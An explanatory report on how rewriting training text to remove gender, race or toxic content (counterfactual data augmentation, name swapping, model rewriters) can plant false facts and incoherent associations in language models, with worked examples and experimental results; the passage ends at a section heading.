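# How rewriting training text to remove harmful terms can corrupt a language model's factual knowledge

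## How training text is rewritten, and what damage would mean

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text, its training corpus, to predict the next word or a missing word in a passage. Developers sometimes change that text before training, hoping to weaken the model's stereotypes and make its language cleaner. They swap "he" and "she" so that the model will not associate engineering with men, replace one name with another, or have a second model rewrite abusive passages politely. But the model also learns facts from the corpus, and altering a sentence to remove a stereotype can make it false. It is an open question how many of these falsehoods the model learns.

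### How a model picks up facts

A language model learns facts by learning to predict the words in its training text. During training on the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow "is", and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to make "Tokyo" slightly more probable there. The procedure doesn't check whether the sentence is true, so if the sentence had ended in "Osaka", it would have made "Osaka" more probable.

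Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon, into the training data of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate states and training data. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave the invented fact jumped, then fell until the passage appeared again. The model's knowledge built up when these small gains accumulated faster than they faded. The gain was largest when the test repeated a sentence from the passage and smaller when the test paraphrased it. That gap almost closed when the model saw the passage in new wordings instead of identical copies. This matters for rewriting because a program that swaps words wherever they occur produces the false version of a fact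 in as many different wordings as the true one had.

The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that a model answers a factual question more accurately when the corpus contains more related documents, and less accurately when researchers remove them. But *LMEnt* (2025), a toolkit for tracing knowledge back to training text, records a model forgetting 5.2 percent of facts with more than a thousand mentions and learning 8 percent of those with ten or fewer. Models also tend to learn facts late in training. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for viewing a model's predictions at successive points in training, shows a very small model completing a line of code after 1,000 steps and common phrases after 2,000 to 3,000, but predicting "Tokyo" only after 8,000 and "Washington" after 32,000. In controlled experiments, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026)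 found that changing the make-up of the training text changed which stages of learning appeared and when.

### Why anyone rewrites the text

Leaving the training text unchanged does not avoid harm, because a model learns stereotypes from it in the same way that it learns the capitals of countries. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, cite an estimate that 70 percent of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, measured how strongly models tied occupations to one gender during training, and found that the bias grew as the predictions improved. The consequences reach people who never use a language model. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, point to earlier findings of racial and gender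 bias in software that matches résumés to jobs.

### Swapping from a word list

Lu and colleagues introduced the best-known remedy, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). A program holds a list of word pairs such as he–she, actor–actress and king–queen. It makes a copy of the corpus, replaces every listed word in the copy with its partner, and adds the copy to the original. If D is the original corpus and c is the swap, then

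new corpus = D ∪ c(D)

Three invented sentences show what this does. The swaps all come from the list that Lu and colleagues printed.

| Original sentence (D) | Swapped copy (c(D)) |
| --- | --- |
| The engineer said he was late. | The engineer said she was late. |
| In 1920 American women won the right to vote. | In 1920 American men won the right to vote. |
| Tom has a bachelor's degree and he teaches chemistry. | Tom has a spinster's degree and she teaches chemistry. |

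The first row shows the method's intended effect, because "engineer" now appears equally often with both pronouns. The copy in the second row is false. The copy in the third row is nonsense because the list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and contains no first names.

Lu and colleagues wrote their definition for labeled data, where each training example has an input and a correct output. The program changes only the input and keeps the output, on the modest assumption that the right answer should not depend on gender. A language model has no separate labels. It learns to predict the text itself, so the swapped words become part of the correct output.

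This full form of CDA is often called two-sided, and the model trains on all six sentences. In the one-sided form, it trains only on the three in the right-hand column. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) proposed a third variant, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), in *It's All in the Name*. For each document, the program either makes the swaps throughout or leaves the text unchanged, with equal probability. They objected that CDA's duplication produces text unlike any natural text, because almost every word occurs an even number of times and the vocabulary is too small for the length.

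The variants differ in the mix of true and false statements they give the model. If a hundred documents mention the vote of 1920, two-sided CDA produces a hundred true statements and a hundred false ones, CDS produces about fifty of each, and one-sided CDA produces only a hundred false ones. The one-sided form was less drastic as Webster and colleagues used it, because they applied it as an extra round of training to models that had already learned from ordinary text. It shifted the associations further than the two-sided form did, sometimes so far that professions became tied to the opposite gender from the one in the original data.

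Lu and colleagues addressed part of the factual problem with a refined version that does not swap a word that refers to the same thing as a proper noun (coreference). "Queen Elizabeth" stays a queen, and Tom stays "he". But the refined version still produces the spinster's degree and the false sentence about 1920, since neither "bachelor's" nor "women" refers to anyone with a name. Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected that if the program leaves a sentence about Tom the powerful executive unchanged and then adds the copy, the corpus contains the link between "he" and "executive" twice. Their own program also swaps first names, using 2,500 male and 2,500 female names that it matches by how common and how strongly gendered they are. Tom's pronouns then agree with his new name, but Isaac Newton may also get a woman's first name in a sentence that reads perfectly well.

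A simple exchange of terms doesn't work with more than two groups. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, set two conditions for swapping religions or races. If "Christian" becomes "Muslim", then "church" must become "mosque", not "synagogue". Also, Christians and Jews in the same sentence must not both become Muslims. Their program therefore reassigns all the groups in a sentence at once. These rules keep each sentence internally consistent, but they don't ensure that it stays true.

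### Rewriting with a trained model, and replacing names

A word list does not distinguish "bachelor" meaning an unmarried man from "bachelor" in "bachelor's degree", so Qian and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite passages by hand and trained a model on the 98,583 rewrites. The model takes a passage, a word in it (such as "her") and a target (such as "man"), and changes whatever depends on that word, including later names and nouns. It handles gender, race and age, and its output was closer to human rewriting than the output of two rule-based programs.

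A trained rewriter does not keep the facts. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that theirs turns Queen Victoria into a "King Victor" and weakens every association with a group, stereotyped or not. A trained rewriter avoids many errors like "Tom … she", but its false statements are fluent and consistent from sentence to sentence, which may well make them easier to learn.

More recent methods use larger models for more of the rewriting. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gendered words, then have a language model rephrase the sentence with more context, because text with only the words swapped is less like the text the target model originally learned from. Detoxification replaces offensive text with an inoffensive version meant to keep its meaning. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang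 and colleagues (2026) generate several versions of a passage and keep the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and closeness to the original.

Developers also replace names to make a model forget what it knows about a person or a book. They take text about that subject, replace the real names with generic or invented ones, and train the model further on the altered text. Because this loss of knowledge is intended, damage here means anything else the model loses or gets wrong as a result.

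### Why not delete the text instead?

Many developers filter text before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic filters that remove or redact personal data and sexual content. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical material from a corpus, down to single words and pieces of words. Their largest models then performed on medical text as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering seems to suit specialized knowledge like this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports lasting results against precise scientific knowledge, which comes from few documents, and much weaker results against toxicity.

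What deletion leaves behind is a gap. A model that has read nothing about a subject may still answer wrongly, but its wrong answers have no particular reason to agree. Rewriting can supply the reason, since every altered document points to the same wrong answer. (Deletion is not quite innocent either. A filter that removes the rebuttals of a myth and leaves the myth standing will mislead a model too.)

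The argument against deleting harmful text is that it removes too much. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Deletion also harms the people the filter should protect. Text that insults a minority is often about that minority, and a filter that drops every page containing a slur also drops pages where someone objects to the slur. Rewriting is meant to keep such material. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using a model to rewrite more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmful text to explain the risks, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same technique with the stated aim of preserving useful facts.

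*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) compared redaction and rewriting on the same set of documents. These were generated descriptions of 10,000 invented companies, each with a current chief executive, whose name counted as public, and a future one, whose name counted as private. A model trained on the raw descriptions answered 32 percent of the questions about public facts correctly. A model trained on the output of a commercial redaction tool answered none correctly, because the tool removed personal names whether they were private or not. A model trained on text rewritten by a language model answered 25 percent correctly and did not reveal the private names. The scores do not show what kind of errors caused the seven-point drop. The model may have guessed at random, or it may have given the same wrong name each time.

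### Three kinds of damage

In this report, a false belief is a wrong answer that a model gives consistently across different wordings of a question. The term doesn't imply that the model has inner experience. A model that completes "In 1920 American … won the right to vote" with "men" may only be reproducing a string of words. If it also answers "men" when asked who gained the vote under the Nineteenth Amendment, it has a false belief.

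A definition is broken when the meaning a model learns for a word or fixed phrase no longer matches its use, because substitution put the term into the wrong contexts or took it out of the right ones. For example, the word list from Lu and colleagues pairs "governor" with "matron". A model trained on enough sentences about matrons signing state budgets might come to use "matron" for the head of a state government.

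An incoherent association is a learned link between things that do not fit together, such as between a male name and the pronoun "she". It doesn't have to involve a claim about the world, so a test of factual knowledge can miss it.

### From an error in the text to an error in the model

The rewriting errors described so far are all in the training text. Anyone can find them by reading, and they are often absurd, but their presence in the corpus does not establish that the model has learned them. The model will learn a false version only if it appears often enough to outlast the forgetting that Chang and colleagues observed, and if it is not outweighed by true versions elsewhere in the corpus or from earlier training. Experiments with contradictory text give some evidence of when that happens. Much of the dispute over rewriting is about whether errors in the text become errors in the model.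 A critic who quotes a ridiculous sentence from the corpus and a defender who cites the model's unchanged test score may both be right.

A model's factual drift is the change in its answers to the same factual questions when it is trained on the rewritten text instead of the original. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of drift because gains can offset losses. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly after training on the original text and 58 after training on the rewritten text, it may have lost two correct answers, or lost twelve and gained ten.

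Any such comparison needs a matched control, a model trained for the same time on the same text without the rewriting. Suppose a team takes a finished model, trains it further on gender-swapped Wikipedia and finds that it has forgotten some geography. The swapping may be the cause, but further training on any text can make a model forget. The team can separate the two causes only by training a second copy of the model for equally long on unswapped Wikipedia. Qian and colleagues trained a matched pair from scratch, using the same design and the same 16 gigabytes of text, with the rewriting for one model (FairBERTa) and without it for the other (RoBERTa). For their larger comparison, on 160 gigabytes, they used a RoBERTa that another team had trained and published, which is a looser match. Even a well-matched pair will differ somewhat by chance, because two training runs on identical text do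 not produce identical models. Xie and Lukasiewicz therefore ran their training five times with different random starting points.

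## What readers find in rewritten text

The simplest way to check a rewriting program is to read its output. Most teams that have done so print a few bad sentences as a warning, but two counted errors in random samples. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, judged 4.4 percent of their swapped sentences incorrect. Experts working with Qian and colleagues found changed facts in 44.7 percent of rewritten passages. These figures measure different things, and a fix that reduces the share of incorrect sentences can increase the share of passages with changed facts.

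### Impossible sentences

A program that swaps gendered words from a list changes "she" to "he" but leaves "pregnant" and "menopause" as they were, because the list doesn't contain them. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a review of the field, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) warn that blind swapping produces nonsense. Their example, taken from earlier work on Bollywood films, is "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth".

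A sentence about a man giving birth isn't always false, since some transgender men give birth. Qian and colleagues kept rewrites that changed a person's gender but not the body parts, to include transgender people, though they thought such cases were rare. Two-sided counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) distorts the frequencies, because the resulting corpus mentions men giving birth exactly as often as women.

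Two papers use a language model to swap genders in test questions, not training text, and they treat details tied to gender in opposite ways. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) works with first-person stories about conflicts. Its instructions to the model include an example in which a male narrator with a pregnant wife becomes a woman with a husband. The pregnancy moves to her, and the new text reads "I said I was feeling exhausted from the pregnancy". If a swap would make the story contradictory, the model must answer only "shift not logical". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tests medical advice, tells the model to swap the patient's gender and keep all other medical content exactly as written. Under that rule, a man with prostate cancer would become a woman with prostate cancer. The rule suits an experiment in which only gender should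 vary. Moving the pregnancy makes the story more believable, but in an account of real events, it would make the text wrong about who was pregnant as well as about the narrator's gender.

### Pronouns that clash with names

Gupta and colleagues set out to train a smaller copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that would be less biased than the original. They used a word list to swap gendered words in web text and left first names unchanged. They then read 500 randomly chosen sentences from the result and judged 22 incorrect, which is 4.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.9 to 6.6 percent.

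Most of the 22 were mismatches between a name and a pronoun. In one, the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia had an interesting outing "as she only allowed 1 hit". Text like this could teach a model an incoherent association.

Gupta and colleagues do not define "incorrect". They acknowledge that their method guarantees neither grammar nor facts, but they give no separate count of false statements. A reader who judges a sentence by how it reads would accept the claim that American men won the vote in 1920. Their program also worked on stretches of text up to 1,024 tokens long, whereas the sample consisted of sentences. If the name is in one sentence and the pronoun in the next, neither sentence looks wrong by itself. Nor do they say whether every sampled sentence contained a swapped word. If some did not, the error rate among the sentences that the program really changed was higher than 4.4 percent.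 The figure is best taken as the rate of errors that show on the surface. (A better swap was not their aim. They wanted to find out whether a crude one would reduce bias.)

Swapping English pronouns can also cause purely grammatical errors. "Her" corresponds to "him" in some positions and "his" in others, and Qian and colleagues give a sentence that needs one of each: "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". A rule-based program they tested turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek". Replacing "he" with the singular "they" can break verb agreement, as in "they already is thinking". In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) name ungrammatical output as one of the two main weaknesses of swapping words from a dictionary. The other is that the method leaves words outside the dictionary unchanged. Researchers still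 use pronoun swapping in pretraining experiments, as in *Rewriting History* (2025).

### Leaving named people alone

The refined program from Lu and colleagues exempts named people, so it would have kept Onelki Garcia male, but it also reduced bias less. They measured bias as the gap between the probability that a model gives an occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". Swapping every listed word reduced the average gap by 85 percent, while the refined program reduced it by only 46 percent. The corpus came from Wikipedia, where a text about an engineer or a judge usually names the person, so the exemption presumably left unchanged many of the sentences that contributed to the imbalance. The corpus was also small, with 36,718 sentences, about 7,600 of which contained a gendered word.

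The exemption also depends on knowing which words refer to the same person. For one of their tasks, Lu and colleagues had a dataset where this was already marked. Large corpora aren't marked this way, so Hall Maudslay and colleagues used software to find the links when they rebuilt the method for Wikipedia. Whenever the software misses a link between a name and a pronoun, the two can clash again.

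*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) describes a more radical way to avoid clashes by removing the names before swapping. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". No pronoun can clash with "E1", but the sentence no longer makes a true or false claim about anyone. That hardly matters for a program that only has to work out which words refer to the same person, which is what the method was designed for. A language model trained on such text could not learn who did what.

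### Swapping the names as well

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names as well as pronouns. They took the names from United States birth records since 1879 and paired them using the number of boys and the number of girls who received each name.

Pairing names by frequency alone could match John with Taylor, a name that both men and women use. A man called Taylor would then become John, while the pronouns referring to him became female. Pairing names only by how strongly they belong to one gender could match James with the much rarer Sybil. "Sybil" would then occur mostly in sentences that used to be about men, and would become a new marker for male contexts. Some names, such as Amber, Rose and Mark, are also ordinary words, so the program uses name-recognition software to avoid replacing them when they aren't names.

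This repair removes most clashes and doesn't require working out who "she" refers to. It fails for names outside the list of 5,000, which stay the same while their pronouns change. Onelki is probably one of those names.

Successfully swapping a name to match the new gender can produce a person who never existed. In an example Qian and colleagues give from their own rewriter, the Swansea striker Lee Trundle becomes Lisa Trundle, with the same lucrative image-rights deal. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so a reader has to know some football to notice the error, whereas "Onelki Garcia … she" can be spotted without knowing any baseball. Swapping names therefore reduces visible errors partly by turning them into errors that readers miss.

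How new names are chosen also affects how consistent the false statements are with one another. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used fixed pairs, so a man whose name was on the list got the same new first name in every document the program altered. Gupta and colleagues used random replacements in a separate experiment on race. In one of their sentences the surname Vazquez became Banks, and the same person might have a different surname elsewhere in the corpus. Their count of 22 errors in 500 covers only the gender swaps.

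In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) needed gender-swapped passages for a test of pronoun resolution. They classed a swap as invalid if it contradicted common knowledge, for instance by changing the gender of a historical person. To avoid such swaps, they drew their passages mainly from fiction, asked annotators to reject contradictions, and then discarded any remaining passage that mentioned a real person. This works for a test of about a thousand items, but a general training corpus can't exclude all text about real people.

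### Gendered endings and human editors

In many languages, swapping the gender of a noun also means changing the articles and adjectives that go with it. The Spanish for "the German engineer is very skilled" is "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" for a man and "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman, so four of the six words change. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) built a program that makes these changes throughout a sentence.

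The program first draws a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. It then gives every possible set of grammatical tags (such as "masculine singular") a probability:

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here m is the set of tags, T is the tree, p is the parts of speech, and the product runs over all links between a word i and a word j, where ℓ is the type of link. The factor ψ is large when two linked words agree as the grammar requires. The factor φ equals a constant α, greater than 1, if a word keeps its original tag and 1 otherwise, so a larger α makes tag changes less likely. To rewrite the example, the program sets the tag of "ingeniero" to feminine and finds the most probable tags for the other words. A second model then supplies the new endings.

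Native speakers had rewritten 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. The program produced the right word form 90 percent of the time in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew, counting words that needed no change. It missed about a quarter of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. It had particular trouble with phrases containing "and". Given "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), it could make the engineer female and leave the writer male, because two nouns joined by "and" do not normally have to share a gender. The program had no information about which nouns refer to the same person. Adding that information would have created loops in the tree and made the calculation inexact.

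*Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) reports a further gap in French and Italian, where the correct form of some determiners (words like "the" and "my") depends on the rest of the sentence. A model that inflects single words is not given that context. In French, for example, "my" is "ma" before a feminine noun, but "mon" if the next word begins with a vowel.

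Later projects brought in human editors. *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique* (Nahurna and Romanyshyn, 2025) used language models, with human involvement, to swap the genders in Ukrainian sentences containing job titles, then trained a model on the results. In *CORGI-PM* (2023), a Chinese corpus, editors neutralise the text instead, on the grounds that swapping can produce nonsense when the bias lies in a description or an attitude. A "cleaning woman" becomes a "cleaner", which loses a detail but states nothing false. One original sentence reads, in translation, "I wanted the world, and the world then belonged to men." A swap would have changed "men" to "women". The editors kept the sentence and added after it that the world should belong to people regardless of gender.

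### The trained rewriter and King Victor

Qian and colleagues trained their rewriter on PANDA, a dataset produced by human editing on a larger scale. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers marked words that referred to a gender, race or age group, recorded which group each word meant, and rewrote the passage to refer to a different group, changing as little else as possible.

One passage, from a reading test, describes the young Queen Victoria's quarrels with her mother. The worker had to make Victoria a man and wrote "King Victor", as did the trained rewriter. Both versions keep Buckingham Palace, the prime minister Melbourne and Victoria's suitor Albert. The task was to change only Victoria, so Albert is still a man, and the passage now describes a nineteenth-century British king preparing to marry a man. It discusses Albert's education for the role he would play "as his husband". Qian and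 colleagues note that another worker might have chosen a different name, and they give "King Jacob" as an equally acceptable result.

The rewriter also changes facts about groups and ages. It turned the question "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" into one about how many women lived there. In a passage from a novel, it changed the narrator's upcoming birthday from the eleventh to the twentieth.

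To check PANDA's quality, four experts examined 300 randomly chosen human rewrites, with two experts reading each one. The published table counts a problem if either expert tagged it. The last column below is derived from the agreement rates that Qian and colleagues report with that table.

| Problem | Tagged by at least one expert | Tagged by both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed fact | 44.7% | 18.7% |
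| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Unsuitable word marked at the start | 18.7% | 6.7% |
| Typo or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrongly left unchanged | 3.7% | 0.3% |

The 95 percent interval for the 44.7 percent figure is about 39 to 50 percent. The figure can't be applied to a whole training corpus, because Qian and colleagues selected passages rich in names and in words for groups of people, and most text contains fewer of both. The experts also read rewrites by people, not the output of the trained rewriter. They disagreed about changed facts in 26 percent of the passages, more than for any other problem. The category is loose, covering the invention of King Victor but also an "Asian Austin Powers" and newly coined phrases. Still, the audit shows that readers who look for changed facts find many, including in text that would pass a check for grammar and pronouns.

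The rewritten text also still contained mismatched pronouns. Workers sometimes lost track of them in long passages, and one account of Charles Darwin's student days included the sentence "In her second year he neglected his medical studies".

Qian and colleagues do not regard the changed facts as a flaw in principle. They argue that research is not strictly obliged to reproduce the world exactly, and that a text might describe a past in which the first human on the Moon was nonbinary. They present their work as evidence that rewriting can make models fairer, not as advice to rewrite everything. This defence is fair for an experiment on bias but weaker for a general language model, because the King Victor passage is not labelled as alternative history.

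Qian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that their method may not suit every task, and give the example of detecting misinformation, where people's names and genders should stay as they are. For tasks that depend on real facts, they propose teaching the rewriter to leave known entities alone, perhaps with entity linking, which matches a name in a text to an entry in a database. This would leave Queen Victoria unchanged, but it would also bring back the trade-off that Lu and colleagues ran into, because the biographies of well-known people would keep their imbalance. The rewriter would still change people too obscure for the database. It would also still change a question about the population of Warsaw, where the altered word doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Qian and colleagues left the idea for later work and rewrote the training text of their own model, FairBERTa,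 without it.

### Words with a second meaning

Like "bachelor", other words on the list from Lu and colleagues have a second meaning unrelated to gender. The sentences below are invented, but each swap is on the list.

| Original sentence | After the swap |
| --- | --- |
| The museum owns three Egyptian mummies. | The museum owns three Egyptian daddies. |
| The dam burst after a week of rain. | The sire burst after a week of rain. |
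| The farmer sows wheat in October. | The farmer boars wheat in October. |
| Tapeworms weaken their hosts. | Tapeworms weaken their hostesses. |
| The new law grandfathers existing permits. | The new law grandmothers existing permits. |

Such errors can corrupt a definition in both directions, putting "daddies" in museums and "mummies" in texts that were about fathers. The exemption for named people doesn't prevent these errors, because none of these sentences mentions a named person. Grammatical tags would help with some of them. The refined program from Lu and colleagues already uses tags to choose between "him" and "his", and a similar check could distinguish the verb "sows" from the animals. It could not distinguish the two meanings of "mummies", because both are nouns.

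Race words have the same problem, since "black" and "white" are also colours. Qian and colleagues describe how a program working from a list would turn a white shirt into "an Asian shirt". The error in their chess example is harder to notice. "The white pawn attacked the black bishop" becomes "the black pawn attacked the black bishop", which is grammatical but impossible under the rules of chess. Some earlier researchers took the two words off their lists. This avoids such errors, but it also leaves the words unchanged where they describe people, which is the text the method was meant to rewrite.

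A person or a trained rewriter can usually tell whether a word like "white" refers to a colour or a group of people. Fixed phrases are harder, because the word does refer to a group, but the phrase as a whole has its own meaning. A crowdworker asked to change the age group in a passage about the book *Invisible Victims* rewrote the title as "Invisible Young (18-44)". Other workers turned "white-trash" into "black-trash", a slur that was not in the original text, and "white supremacy" into "cherokee supremacy", which casts a historically oppressed people as the oppressor.

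Qian and colleagues tried to find the offensive cases with an automatic classifier for toxic language. The classifier mostly flagged passages with explicit content that their experts considered harmless, such as a description of a scarred and bloody face. So they compared the changed phrases by hand, picked out 50 harmful ones and deleted the 43 examples that contained them. They expected other harmful examples to remain in the dataset.

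## Experiments with contradictory training text

When a program replaces terms in only part of a corpus, the corpus contains two versions of the same fact, the true one in the original sentences and the false one in the altered ones. Which version the model gives depends partly on how often it has seen each, whether the errors follow a pattern, and how plainly and consistently the text states them.

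### Counting the sentences about Queen Victoria

Take a model that does nothing but reproduce the frequencies in its training text, and a corpus with 100 sentences in which "she" refers to Queen Victoria, each in a different document. The model gives "she" the probability

P(she) = S / (S + H)

where S is the number of sentences that call Victoria "she" and H is the number that call her "he". In the original corpus S is 100 and H is 0, so the probability is 1.

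Two-sided CDA adds a copy in which all 100 sentences say "he", so the probability of "she" falls to 100/200, or 0.5. Counterfactual data substitution (CDS) swaps about half of the documents, which leaves about 50 sentences of each kind and again gives 0.5. One-sided CDA keeps only the swapped sentences, so the probability is 0. With Lu and colleagues' exemption for named people, the copy repeats the original, so all 200 sentences say "she" and the probability is 1. Swapping first names too, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues do, also gives 1, because no sentence calls Victoria "he". But the copy contains 100 sentences about a king who never existed, named King Victor if the program pairs "Victoria" with "Victor".

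The word list also includes "queen", so without the exemption or the name swap, the altered sentences read "King Victoria … he". The figures above therefore apply only to prompts that contain her name without a title. After "Queen Victoria", a model trained with two-sided CDA could still choose "she" every time, because that title always goes with "she" in its corpus. The question "Was Victoria a king or a queen?" contains no such clue, and "King Victoria" and "Queen Victoria" appear equally often in the corpus.

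The model has often already trained on ordinary text, as in the experiments by Webster and colleagues. If that text called Victoria "she" in N sentences, the fraction's numerator and denominator both increase by N.

| Method | P(she), no earlier text | 100 earlier sentences | 1,000 earlier sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-sided CDA | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| CDS | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| One-sided CDA | 0 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
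| Exemption for named people | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Name swapping | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a thousand earlier sentences, one-sided CDA does only slightly more damage than two-sided CDA, since both add 100 false sentences. A model consistently gives a wrong answer only if the false version has more than half of the probability, and two-sided CDA can produce a tie at worst. In a tie, the model answers "he" half the time, so it has lost the true fact but hasn't learned a false one. One-sided CDA can raise the false version's probability above half, but only if the model has seen fewer than 100 earlier sentences with "she".

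### How much earlier text protects

Some training sentences affect a real model more than others. Chang and colleagues found that what a model learns from a passage fades as it trains on other text, so a thousand old sentences may affect it no more than a hundred recent ones.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured how false text affects facts that a model already knows. They trained eight existing models further on text that included 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matched controls trained on the same text with the true capitals. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals as endings for five differently worded sentences. The false capital was more probable in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models' earlier training text almost certainly contained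 far more than a thousand sentences placing the French capital in Paris, so Paris would have remained much more probable if only the number of statements mattered. Training on 500 statements had a less reliable effect, and the true capital was still more probable in 15 of 33 cases for each of the two smallest models.

Earlier text therefore protects a fact less than the table suggests. But the experiment was a harsh test, because the added statements were short and blunt and none of them gave the true capital. That omission makes them more like one-sided CDA than two-sided CDA.

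The change would not have shown up on a general knowledge test. In a separate run with one model, accuracy on 14,042 exam questions from many subjects fell by 4.39 points after training on false capitals. Nearly all of this decline came from the extra training rather than the false capitals, because accuracy fell just 0.31 points more than in the matched control, a difference within the range of chance.

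When the training text contains both versions of a fact, models seem to keep both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four fairly small models on short biographies of invented people. A thousand people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer, and another thousand had one biography each. A control model trained without the contradicting biographies. The researchers then tracked how each model's prediction changed across its layers, which are the successive steps of its computation. In GPT-2 XL, both versions of the model grew more certain up to layer 40 of 48. After that, the control became almost fully certain, while the other model became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern, and none had an identifiable component that settles such conflicts. This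 fits the counting argument, in which equal numbers of true and false sentences produce uncertainty.

### Scattered errors and errors that follow a rule

Counting true and false sentences assumes that both are equally easy to learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this assumption by training models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to math problems. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

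In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contained a random error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 (the right answer is 2x + 15). In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The models in the main experiment had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (adjustable weights), and later runs used models with up to 3.08 billion.

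The usual way to score such a model is to check whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading when a problem has many possible wrong solutions. In the main corpus the scattered errors could take 12 forms on average. A model that merely copies frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct solution and spreads the other 0.5 over the 12 wrong ones, about 0.04 each. The correct solution then beats any single wrong one by twelve to one, although the model has no leaning towards the truth. Krestnikov's measure adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

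share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ))

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, however many forms the errors can take.

The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0 percent when trained on text with scattered errors and 48.8 percent when trained on text with a single false rule. The second score was slightly below 50 mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5 and 56.8 percent with scattered errors and between 49.3 and 50.7 percent with a single false rule. The smallest models scored below 50 percent even with scattered errors, at least partly because they assigned probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training.

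The models modestly favored correct answers when the errors were scattered, but not when the errors followed a rule. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, they also did better after training with scattered errors (52.8 percent correct) than after training with a false rule (35.5 percent).

The false rule did more harm as it became more common. When 60 percent of the training solutions followed it, the smallest model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent of pairs. Random errors did much less harm than the false rule, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copies frequencies would give the correct one 20 percent of the probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent.

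A natural explanation is that correct solutions share a pattern that the model can learn, whereas it has to memorise random errors one by one. A false rule is also a pattern, so it removes this advantage. Krestnikov tested this by varying the method for choosing each problem's false answer. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed deviations was used. The model could learn this connection, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. In another version, the false answer could be any of the errors possible for that problem, and the choice depended on all the numbers in a way that no model learned. The correct answer's share in that version was between 53 and 56 percent.

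This result is ambiguous because a low share can also mean that the model is less sure of its arithmetic. Compared with only the false answer that the corpus would have used, the correct answer still held about 65 percent in the 474-million-parameter model. Another reason for caution is that Krestnikov withdrew a claim from the paper's first version, that models resist a false rule more strongly the more complicated it is, because the control experiments did not support it. The correct answer also prevailed, at 55.6 percent, over one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov does not know why.

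### Why gender swapping resembles a false rule

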